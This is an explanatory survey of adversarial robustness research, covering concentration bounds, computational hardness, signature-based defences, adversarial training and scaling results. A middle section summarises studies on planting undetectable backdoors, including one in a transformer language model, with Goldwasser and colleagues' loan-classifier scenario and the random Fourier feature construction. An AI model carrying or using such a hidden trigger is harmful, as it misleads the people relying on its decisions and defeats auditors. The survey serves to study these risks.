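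When classes are this compact, robust models may exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that a robust classifier is possible only if at least one class fits almost entirely into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check how far apart real image classes are, so their measurements remove an argument against robust models but don't prove that any exist.

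Even where a concentration bound applies, today's networks are much less robust than it allows. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound using generators trained on two image collections, and compared it with the results of attacks on real classifiers. The table shows how large a change, as a share of the image's length, is enough to alter the answer on a quarter of images.

| Images | Bound for any classifier | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained network |
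| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 36% | 0.39% to 1.4% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.020% to 0.023% | 0.20% |

On CIFAR-10, the bound allows a classifier about 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, though part of this gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness. Gilmer and colleagues found a gap on MNIST without using a generator. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of digits and lay beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which digits vary most. Digits were on average 6.59 away from this set, but only 1.3 away from the errors of an ordinary convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%. In principle, a model could be about as accurate as this network and have its errors five times as far away.

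Concentration can therefore explain only part of the vulnerability that attackers find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that concentration alone probably cannot explain misleading inputs in practice.

### Does higher resolution make models easier to fool?

The same 2026 study tested the effect of dimension directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Earlier comparisons often used different image collections at different sizes, which made it hard to separate the effect of pixel count from the difficulty of the task. For each size and each of three collections, they tested four types of network under four conditions (no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal), giving 192 combinations. They ran a gradient attack on each combination and recorded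 the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

Larger images needed smaller changes. As image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to mislead the most robust model fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated pictures. Averaged over target classes, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class needed about two to four times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks.

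Larger images are easier to attack if the attacker's limit is an average change per pixel, but harder if it is a fixed l2 distance. An image 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide, so a smaller change to each value can add up to a larger total. In l2 distance, the attacker needed 1.3 to 2.7 times as much change at 400 pixels as at 64.

The per-pixel result is also compatible with robust high-resolution models. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a model trained on 64-pixel images. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so misleading the combined classifier should take roughly as much change per pixel as misleading the small model. It would lose some accuracy, because the small images contain less detail. But at least some of the fall in robustness must come from the features the larger networks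 learned to use. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to geometry, to the data and to the design of neural networks.

### A robust model that nobody can train

A successful attack shows that one model is vulnerable, which is compatible with very different prospects for defenders. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four explanations for why every known method produces vulnerable models, and a follow-up paper added a case they had missed. Together they give five possibilities:

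- No robust model exists.
- A robust model exists, but computing its answers takes too long.
- A fast robust model exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
- There is enough data, but finding the model takes too much computation.
- Finding it is feasible, and nobody has yet discovered the right method.

A shortage of data looks unlikely to be the main obstacle to finding a robust model, at least in theory. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn show that if one of N candidate models is robust, the number of examples needed to find a nearly equally robust one grows only with the logarithm of N. The learner tests every candidate on the examples, under attack, and keeps the one that does best. With 2^d candidates, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But no real computer could test 2^d candidates when d is large, so this result doesn't show that a robust model can be found efficiently.

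An artificial task with two classes shows that computation can be the obstacle to learning a robust model. Its inputs look like Gaussian noise in nearly every direction. The classes are well separated in a few hidden directions, but even there their simple statistics match those of noise. Each input also contains one extra value that reveals the class. An ordinary learner can classify accurately using this value, but a small change to it is enough to mislead the learner. A robust learner has to find the hidden directions instead.

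They proved that this is infeasible for any method that learns only from averages over the data, each known to within a small error. Most common training methods work this way, including gradient descent, since the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples. The number of averages needed to find the hidden directions grows exponentially with d. The value that reveals the class is an extreme case of the fragile but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

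*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the restriction on learning methods with an assumption from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast program can distinguish from truly random bits. If it turns 50 bits into 100, it can produce at most 2^50 of the 2^100 possible strings, or about one in 10^15. A truly random string is therefore almost always far from every output. A classifier that checks whether a string is close to any output can separate "generated" from "random" even after many bits have changed, but no fast program can do the same.

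Some generators also have a secret key, such as the two prime factors of a large number, that makes the outputs easy to recognise. A fast robust classifier then exists, because someone could write the key into it, but learning it from examples would mean breaking the generator. As before, adding a bit that gives away the class makes ordinary, non-robust learning easy.

In this construction, the fast classifier with the key is known to tolerate only a fixed number of changed bits, however long the string is. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed this weakness and repaired it with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a program can recover the original string after some bits have changed. Their classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits. The result assumes only that one-way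 functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them.

They also proved a result in the other direction. If a task has a fast robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, the task can be turned into a one-way function, and so into a way of encrypting messages. They would be very surprised if ordinary image recognition gave rise to cryptography, so they suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, a feasible method can probably find it.

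This is a reason for hope, but the argument has gaps. The definition of "infeasible to learn" requires a single efficient attacker whose changes mislead every model that a fast learner could produce. A task might be hard to learn robustly in a weaker sense without producing any cryptography. "Feasible" here also means polynomial time, which can still be far more computation than anyone can carry out.

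### The evidence from human vision

For image recognition, the main evidence that a robust classifier exists is the human visual system. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn cite it, as do Degwekar and colleagues. People recognise objects accurately, and the small changes that mislead networks rarely affect them. If people are robust, a robust classifier exists and a brain can run it in a fraction of a second. That would rule out the first two possibilities for the images people recognise well, leaving only the possibility that such a classifier is hard to find.

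Experiments have made the premise less certain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) computed image changes that misled several networks at once, then showed people the altered images for less than a tenth of a second. The changes shifted people's choices towards the class the attack targeted. The same changes had less effect when they were turned upside down before being added, so people weren't reacting only to a noisier image.

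In *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, Guo and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in the visual systems of monkeys and searched for small image changes that would disturb the neurons' responses. They report that the neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of adversarially trained networks. The monkeys might still have identified the images correctly, since an animal can combine the responses of many neurons.

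*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether small changes to images alter what people report seeing. Changes computed from ordinary networks had hardly any effect. Changes of the same size computed from adversarially trained networks often did alter people's reports, and could push them towards a category the researchers had chosen in advance. Someone who had tried only ordinary networks would have concluded that people were robust to changes of this size.

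Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to an image, so researchers have to attack a substitute network and hope that the resulting images also mislead people. Such transfer attacks can badly understate a weakness, as they did for thermometer encoding. Repeated queries are hardly practical either, because a person judging one image a second without a break would need 23 days to make the two million evaluations per image used in the attack on k-winners-take-all. The known effects on people therefore set only an upper limit on human robustness, and attacks that use a better model of the brain might lower it.

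Scoring the answers is also a problem, because the correct label for most photographs is whatever people say when they look carefully. If a small change made nearly everyone see a dog instead of a cat, even with unlimited time, researchers would probably say the image now showed a dog. Showing the image only briefly avoids this problem, because a careful second look can show that the first answer was wrong, but it tests people under conditions no network faces.

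## Can misleading inputs exist that no feasible search finds?

A model could have a misleading input close to every ordinary one and still be safe to use if finding any of them took more computation than an attacker has. Experiments alone can't show that a model is safe in this way, because a different search might succeed where the ones tried have failed.

### A network that resisted its own gradient

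Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe networks on which the standard gradient attacks mostly failed. They put a small convolutional network, called a front end, in front of an ordinary image classifier. A skip connection carries the image past the front end's convolutional layers, so those layers only compute a correction to the image. They froze the classifier and gave the front end very light adversarial training, with a learning rate of around one millionth and at most one pass through the data.

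The combined network was as accurate as the original classifier on unaltered images. It was differentiable throughout, with no rounding, compression or long loop to spoil the gradient. The table gives its accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255. The last column is for a defence that picks one of three such networks at random each time it classifies an image.

| Attack | One network | Random choice of three |
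| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 70% (with Square Attack added) |
| Square Attack alone | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with an estimated gradient | 5% | 64% |
| PGD that ignores the front end's gradient | 0% | 3% |

Without the front end, plain PGD reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 0%. The misleading inputs still existed with the front end in place, and two searches that never use the network's gradient found nearly all of them. One is Square Attack, and the other estimates the slope by comparing the loss at two nearby points. Both did much worse against the random choice of three networks.

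The attack in the last row worked on both versions. It is a simple case of the backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018, and it suits this defence because the front end barely changes the image.

Boytsov and colleagues attribute the resistance to gradient masking but don't explain how the training produces it. A correction can be tiny and still have a steep slope. For example, 0.001 · sin(10,000t) is never larger than 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. A correction like this would hardly change the image, but its slope could be much larger than the useful part of the gradient.

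Combining the front end with adversarially trained classifiers strengthened the false impression of robustness. A defence that chose randomly among three such networks kept 90.8% accuracy under an extended version of AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% for the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard. When Boytsov and colleagues computed misleading images for the classifiers without their front ends and showed them to the full defence, its accuracy fell to 18.2%.

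Attackers can also smooth a rugged loss, as they did with k-winners-take-all. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) attacked five defences, one of which uses no randomness, by averaging the gradient over 16 nearby points at each step. The averaging lowered that defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.6% under 100-step PGD to 25.9%.

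### Hard in the worst case

Finding a misleading input is NP-hard for networks of ReLU units, so a fast method that worked on every such network could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Solving it means choosing values that make every clause true. No known method is fast on all such puzzles.

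Give the network one pixel per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The original image is uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.5, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

- For each clause, max(0, 1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃), where l is the pixel's value x, or 1 − x if the clause has "not" in front of the variable.
- For each pixel, min(x, 1 − x), which a ReLU unit can compute as x − max(0, 2x − 1).

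The model outputs "cat" if the total is above ½ and "dog" otherwise. The grey image gets "cat", because each pixel adds ½ to the total. If the puzzle has a solution, the matching black-and-white image has a total of 0 and gets "dog".

An attacker who finds any image that gets "dog" has also solved the puzzle, since rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 gives a solution. Suppose rounding left some clause false. Then, before rounding, each l in that clause equalled min(x, 1 − x) for its pixel, so the clause's term and its three pixels' terms would add up to at least 1, and the network would have output "cat". The construction also works for limits much smaller than 0.5, because the first layer can magnify differences from grey.

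This result rules out a fast method that succeeds on every network, but it doesn't protect any particular network, and most may still be easy to attack. For example, if every clause in the puzzle contains a variable without "not", the attacker can turn the whole image white. A puzzle can also be hard because it has no solution, and then the network has no misleading input to find. Image classifiers are built from the same kind of unit, and gradient attacks usually mislead undefended ones within a few steps.

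A defender needs a method that nearly always produces models whose misleading inputs are hard to find. Cryptographers have the same requirement for generating keys, and they have methods that are believed to meet it.

### Signed inputs

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses one of these methods, the digital signature. A signer uses a secret signing key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone can use the matching public verification key to check that the signature belongs to that message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

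They start with any classification task and any classifier h for it that has misleading inputs. They then define a new task, in which each example is made as follows:

1. Draw an input x and its label from the original task.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the signing key.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code.
4. Combine x, the signature and the encoded key into one input, and keep the original label.

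The new classifier recovers the verification key and checks the signature. It returns h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input as tampered with. An attacker succeeds only if the classifier returns a wrong label, so a rejection counts as a failed attack.

If the attacker changes x, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one would require the signing key. If the attacker changes only the signature, the classifier either rejects the input or gives the same answer as before. The attacker could also sign the altered x with a new pair of keys, but the error-correcting code would restore the original verification key unless the attacker changed a large share of its bits.

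Suppose changing 20 bits of x misleads h, signatures are 300 bits long, and the code can repair any 10,000 errors in the 100,000-bit encoded key. Changing at most 320 bits can then produce a misleading input, which consists of the altered x with a valid signature. An attacker with unlimited computation could find the signature by trying all 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁹⁰. A realistic attacker couldn't find it even if allowed to change 10,000 bits, and so could cause errors no more often than the classifier ordinarily makes them, apart from a negligible chance of guessing a signature.

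Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always answer, such as one that reads traffic signs in a moving car. In this version, the signature determines which of two classes an input belongs to. Inputs in class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and those in class 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. An error-correcting code protects both the message and the key. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

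To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker would have to damage every copy, which takes more changes than are allowed. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but the attacker would have to forge it. This classifier makes no errors on ordinary inputs, and a feasible attack has almost no chance of success. An attacker with unlimited computation could mislead it on every input in class 0, which is half of all inputs.

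The paper's standard definition gives the attacker only black-box access. The attacker receives the input and its label, can query the classifier, and can draw new examples from the task. This would be a weak guarantee for most defences, since masking the gradient can also stop attackers who only send queries. Here the security argument also holds for white-box access, because neither of these classifiers contains a secret. The verification key comes with each input and the classifier never receives the signing key, so reading the code would only show the attacker how to check signatures.

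A different classifier for the same task might have no misleading inputs at all. To address this objection, Garg and colleagues apply the first construction to a task that no fast learner can learn robustly, like those in the work of Bubeck and Degwekar. Every model that a fast learner can produce for the new task has misleading inputs close to nearly all ordinary ones, but there is still a classifier for it that no feasible attacker can mislead more often than it errs anyway.

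These results assume that signatures are hard to forge, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose attackers with unlimited computation can mislead a model on at least 50% of inputs, and fast attackers on at most 10%. Garg and colleagues show how to turn this gap into logical formulas that nearly always have a solution, but one that fast programs almost never find. A computer can train the model, draw an input, and write a formula whose solutions are the misleading inputs near it. At least half of these formulas have a solution, but a fast program solves at most a tenth of them. If the task is instead to solve any 300 formulas out of 1,000, about 500 or more have a solution, while a fast program should solve only about 100. Repeating this bundling makes the gap almost complete.

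The theorem requires that a fast program can generate the task's examples and check whether a change is within the limit. Such puzzles can exist only if P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Under these conditions, any proof that no fast search can find a model's misleading inputs must either make an assumption or prove that conjecture.

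### Misleading inputs that need a key

Someone training a model can use the same tool to hide misleading inputs in it deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) imagines a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

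In the most general construction, the company adds a signature check to an existing classifier. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and reverses its answer if the signature is valid. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a signature could replace the lowest-order bit of each of the 3,072 values, changing no value by more than 1/255.

The company can use its signing key to produce a misleading version of any image. No feasible search without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original give different answers, even if the searcher has the altered classifier's full code. So if the original had no misleading inputs, the altered classifier has one next to every image that no feasible white-box attack can find.

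The backdoor is undetectable only to someone with black-box access. An auditor who read the code might notice the signature check and become suspicious, but still could not forge a signature.

Two other constructions are undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. One is for random Fourier features, an older method in which a network with one hidden layer computes

h(x) = sign( w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

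The vectors gᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, which reverses the sign of the answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no fast program can tell these vectors from genuinely random ones, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Several newer encryption methods rely on the same problems. The trainer follows the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers, so a bank that demanded proof of correct training would also need proof that the random numbers had not been tampered with. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find k by subtracting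 one from the other.

The other construction is for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It hides a pattern that involves only a few of the input values, and its security depends on such patterns being hard to find in random data.

### Why a working verifier rules this out

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose that a training procedure always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If the procedure could be backdoored undetectably, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier with a misleading input close to every ordinary input, and no fast test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

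But this can't happen if a fast program, called a verifier, can certify the models that the training procedure produces. Suppose the verifier is sound, meaning that it never issues a false certificate, and that it certifies 60% of ordinary images on honestly trained models for changes of up to 8/255. On a backdoored model, every image has a change within that limit that reverses the answer, so the verifier must certify 0%. Running it on 100 images would be enough to tell the two models apart, so someone with the weights could detect the backdoor.

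For the same limit on input changes, a training procedure therefore cannot have both a fast, sound verifier that often succeeds and a backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access. If the lattice problems are hard, training with random Fourier features has such a backdoor, so it has no such verifier. This holds even if the trainer sets the last layer's weights by a method that certifies robustness, because those certificates cover only small changes to the cosine features, and the backdoor reverses every feature with a small change to the input.

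The argument doesn't rule out the signature backdoor, because a tester who can only send queries can't run a verifier that needs the weights. A dishonest trainer could also use a backdoor that makes larger changes than the certificates cover.

### Newer backdoors

The two constructions that withstand white-box inspection apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Later work by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, covers any training method, as long as an honest company would also apply indistinguishability obfuscation to its networks before releasing them. This technique hides how a program works without changing what it does. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use.

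*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of secrecy, where even an auditor with unlimited computation can't reliably tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Such an auditor could check every possible change to an image, and so would notice if only the backdoored network had a misleading input next to every ordinary one. The honestly trained network must therefore nearly always have such inputs too. The key gives its owner a quick way to find them in the backdoored network.

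Two other papers from 2026 target image classifiers that have already been trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs are hard to extend to this case, because those proofs compare the tampered weights with a known random distribution and the weights of a trained network don't follow one. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also describes earlier work that built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer language model. No fast attacker can trigger that backdoor, even with access to the weights, although an auditor might be able to detect it.

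Some of the constructions now exist as working programs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a signature backdoor for image classification that works as intended, although checking the signatures adds a lot of computation. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the cosine version.

### How much computation a defender needs

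Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask how the computing budgets of attackers and defenders affect who wins. They prove that every learnable classification task allows at least one of the following:

- A watermark: the owner of a model can plant hidden errors in it that show when someone else is using a copy. The inputs that reveal them look ordinary, and a user of the copy can't correct its answers to them. Someone who trained a model independently could answer them correctly.
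- A defence: the defender trains an accurate model and can tell when a set of inputs comes from an attacker, unless the model handles those inputs well anyway.
- A transferable attack: the attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but cause too many errors in every model that a defender with a similar budget could build.

The proof treats the task as a game between a player who plants a watermark and a player who tries to remove it. Someone who can spot the watermark's special inputs, or answer them correctly, can catch an attacker the same way, so a strong strategy for removing watermarks is also a defence. If no such strategy exists, the planted inputs are either a watermark or an attack that works on every model.

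If a defence exists under the assumptions of Głuch and colleagues, a defender with a computing budget of S operations can resist attackers whose budget is somewhat below √S. Their rule of thumb is that about T² operations are enough to defend against an attacker who can use T. Against an attacker who can use 10¹² operations, about 10²⁴ would be enough, which is a trillion times as many. A smaller budget may also be enough.

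They also construct a task on which an attacker with a smaller budget beats every defender. Inputs are points on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that lets a program classify them without decrypting them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and encrypts a point close to it. A model is most likely to err near the line, but the defender can't tell that the encrypted point is there.

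Suppose the target error rate is 1%. The attacker picks points from a narrow band around the line that contains about 1% of the circle. A defender with a much larger budget may have a model that errs on only 0.1% of all points, but these errors all lie inside the band, so the model errs on about 10% of the band. The attacker sends an encrypted point half of the time, to match the usual mixture, which gives an error rate of about 5%. That is more than the 2% that the definition allows. (Encryption gives each input many valid answers, so this task doesn't quite fit the main theorem.)

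The theorem has little bearing on small changes to photographs, because a defence in this sense only has to detect that a set of inputs differs from ordinary data, and the attacker doesn't have to stay close to any particular image. The theorem also holds only for some input sizes, not for all large ones. It shows that a defence exists for some tasks but doesn't give a practical way to find one, because the proof relies on the best strategy in a game with exponentially many moves.

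### Photographs have no signatures

Garg's constructions show that, if signatures are hard to forge, an attacker with the model's weights and a realistic budget cannot always find a misleading input. One of them, a classifier that always answers, is perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs. Half of those inputs have a misleading input nearby, but no attacker with a realistic budget can find one.

This protection works only if the input's creator signs it before the attacker can change it. A camera could sign its photographs, but the classifier would then reject any picture that someone had cropped or compressed. The signature also wouldn't protect against changes made before the camera takes the picture. An attacker could put a sticker on a road sign, or photograph a printed misleading image, and the camera would sign the result.

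Garg and colleagues left open whether a natural task such as image classification could have similar protection, and none is known. The work of 2025 and 2026 hasn't changed this, because it is about hiding new misleading inputs in a model rather than making existing ones harder to find. Adding a perfectly hidden backdoor to an ordinary image classifier leaves in place all the misleading inputs that PGD could already find.

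## How much robustness does training against attacks buy?

Nobody knows how to hide the misleading inputs of an ordinary image classifier, so a defender has to try to remove them. Adversarial training is the most successful method so far. Where ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images, adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

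minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + r), y) over all permitted changes r ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ. The defender's problem contains the attacker's, so the defender has to attack the network throughout training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical version for CIFAR-10. One iteration goes like this:

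1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8/255 of the original, then run ten steps of PGD against the network's current weights.
3. Compute a loss that combines the network's performance on the unaltered images and on the attacked ones.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.

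The next batch needs a new attack, because images that misled the old weights may not mislead the updated ones. As a result, an iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Weak attacks during training

Training with attacks that take one large gradient step instead of ten small ones would avoid most of the extra computation. But a network can learn to resist single-step attacks without becoming robust. Suppose that along the attack direction, the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 3 halfway to the limit and 0.2 at the limit. A single full-length step lands at the limit, where the loss is low, so training has almost nothing to correct. An attacker who takes smaller steps finds the peak in the middle. Researchers call this training failure catastrophic overfitting.

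*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-100. With perturbations limited to 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.7% after one-step training and 23.8% after ten-step training. At 32/255, the figures were 0% and 4.1%.

Defenders can also use weak attacks for only part of the training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier against one-step attacks for most of the training and three-step attacks in a short final stage. The classifier was 52.5% accurate under 20-step PGD, the same as when they used three-step attacks throughout. When they used one-step attacks throughout, it was 50.6% accurate.

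A weak test can overstate a network's robustness. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest of three networks was slightly more accurate than the middle one under ten-step PGD, at 52.2% against 51.5%, but its accuracy fell to 43.8% under the stronger AutoAttack. Training it against two-step attacks raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.6%, which was higher than the middle network's.

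Training against one kind of attack can also leave a model vulnerable to another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a gradient-guided attack succeeded more than 10% of the time against text classifiers, such as spam filters, that had learned to resist random strings of text. This was true whatever the classifiers' size.

### The best results so far

Without adversarial training, image classifiers keep almost no accuracy under these attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all of them to below 10%. The table shows the best adversarially trained models. The first two rows are the RobustBench leaders, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Wang and colleagues tested the third model themselves with AutoAttack.

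| Images and l∞ limit | Model | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L (2024) | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Model by Wang and colleagues (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In mid-2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so either progress on this test has slowed or researchers have lost interest in it.

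In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network that AutoAttack later reduced to 44.0% accuracy. By 2023 the record for accuracy under attack was 70.7%, helped by larger networks and 50 million synthetic training images. Bartoldson's team reached 73.7% in 2024. MeanSparse then raised the record by about 1.6 points by suppressing small variations in a trained network's features. This could also make the gradient less informative, so the gain is less certain than the others.

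On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack misleads the best network on about a fifth of the images the network otherwise classifies correctly, and the model by Wang and colleagues on about 15%. AutoAttack's gradient-guided searches fail on the rest, though a better attack would probably succeed on some of them. At these limits, the standard attacks don't support the claim that a white-box attacker can mislead any accurate model on nearly any image.

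### What more computation would buy

To find out whether scale alone could close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, except that B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

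With good synthetic images, extra computation is best used to increase the model's size and the amount of training data at about the same rate. The 2023 record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. Its robust accuracy was 70.7%, while a network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The best model in the study took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction extrapolates very far from one family of networks and one training method, and a more efficient method would change the formula's constants. It is therefore better evidence that current methods will not reach that accuracy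 than that no method will.

On ImageNet, scale has helped more. Wang and colleagues raised the record by 11.4 percentage points by increasing the largest network from about 200 million weights to a billion and training it on more than a billion web images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, at a similar scale. Their version kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 without training on ImageNet's labels. Earlier robust versions, made by briefly retraining an ordinary CLIP model, kept at most 42.5%.

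Larger models may also take less computation to protect, relative to their size. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a text classifier ten times as large took ten times as much computation to pretrain, but only about four times as much to defend well enough that a gradient-guided attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

### Attacked images that fool people

The predicted ceiling of 90% may be partly due to a flaw in the test. Under AutoAttack, the best CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images and got about 64% right on average, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

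The team also asked GPT-4 to classify the images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That made 727 images invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and many of these images clearly showed an object of that class. The attacker has changed the correct answer for such an image, so it isn't a misleading input. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the human estimate rises to 96.5%.

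The study was small, and the testers knew its purpose. They also got roughly 11% of the unaltered versions wrong, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and some are hard to recognise. The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The 90.5% figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network rather than people. But a limit of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what some of these pictures show, so no classifier should score 100% on such a test.

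### Accuracy, data and parameters

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier misclassifies 0.5%. Bunzel also made a fairer comparison, between 184 robust models and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

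Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2019 that some tasks make this trade-off unavoidable. In one such task, each input has one reliable value, which indicates the correct class 90% of the time and which the attacker cannot alter enough to matter. It also has 10,000 faint values, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, plus random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the faint values cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses their average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each faint value by 0.06 can make those of one class look exactly like those of the other, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A robust classifier has to ignore the faint values, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

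It is uncertain whether this holds for photographs. The robust CLIP model scored 74.8% on unaltered ImageNet images, while three ordinary CLIP models scored 72.8% to 76.6%. However, the robust model is a larger network trained on more data, so the comparison understates the accuracy lost by training against attacks.

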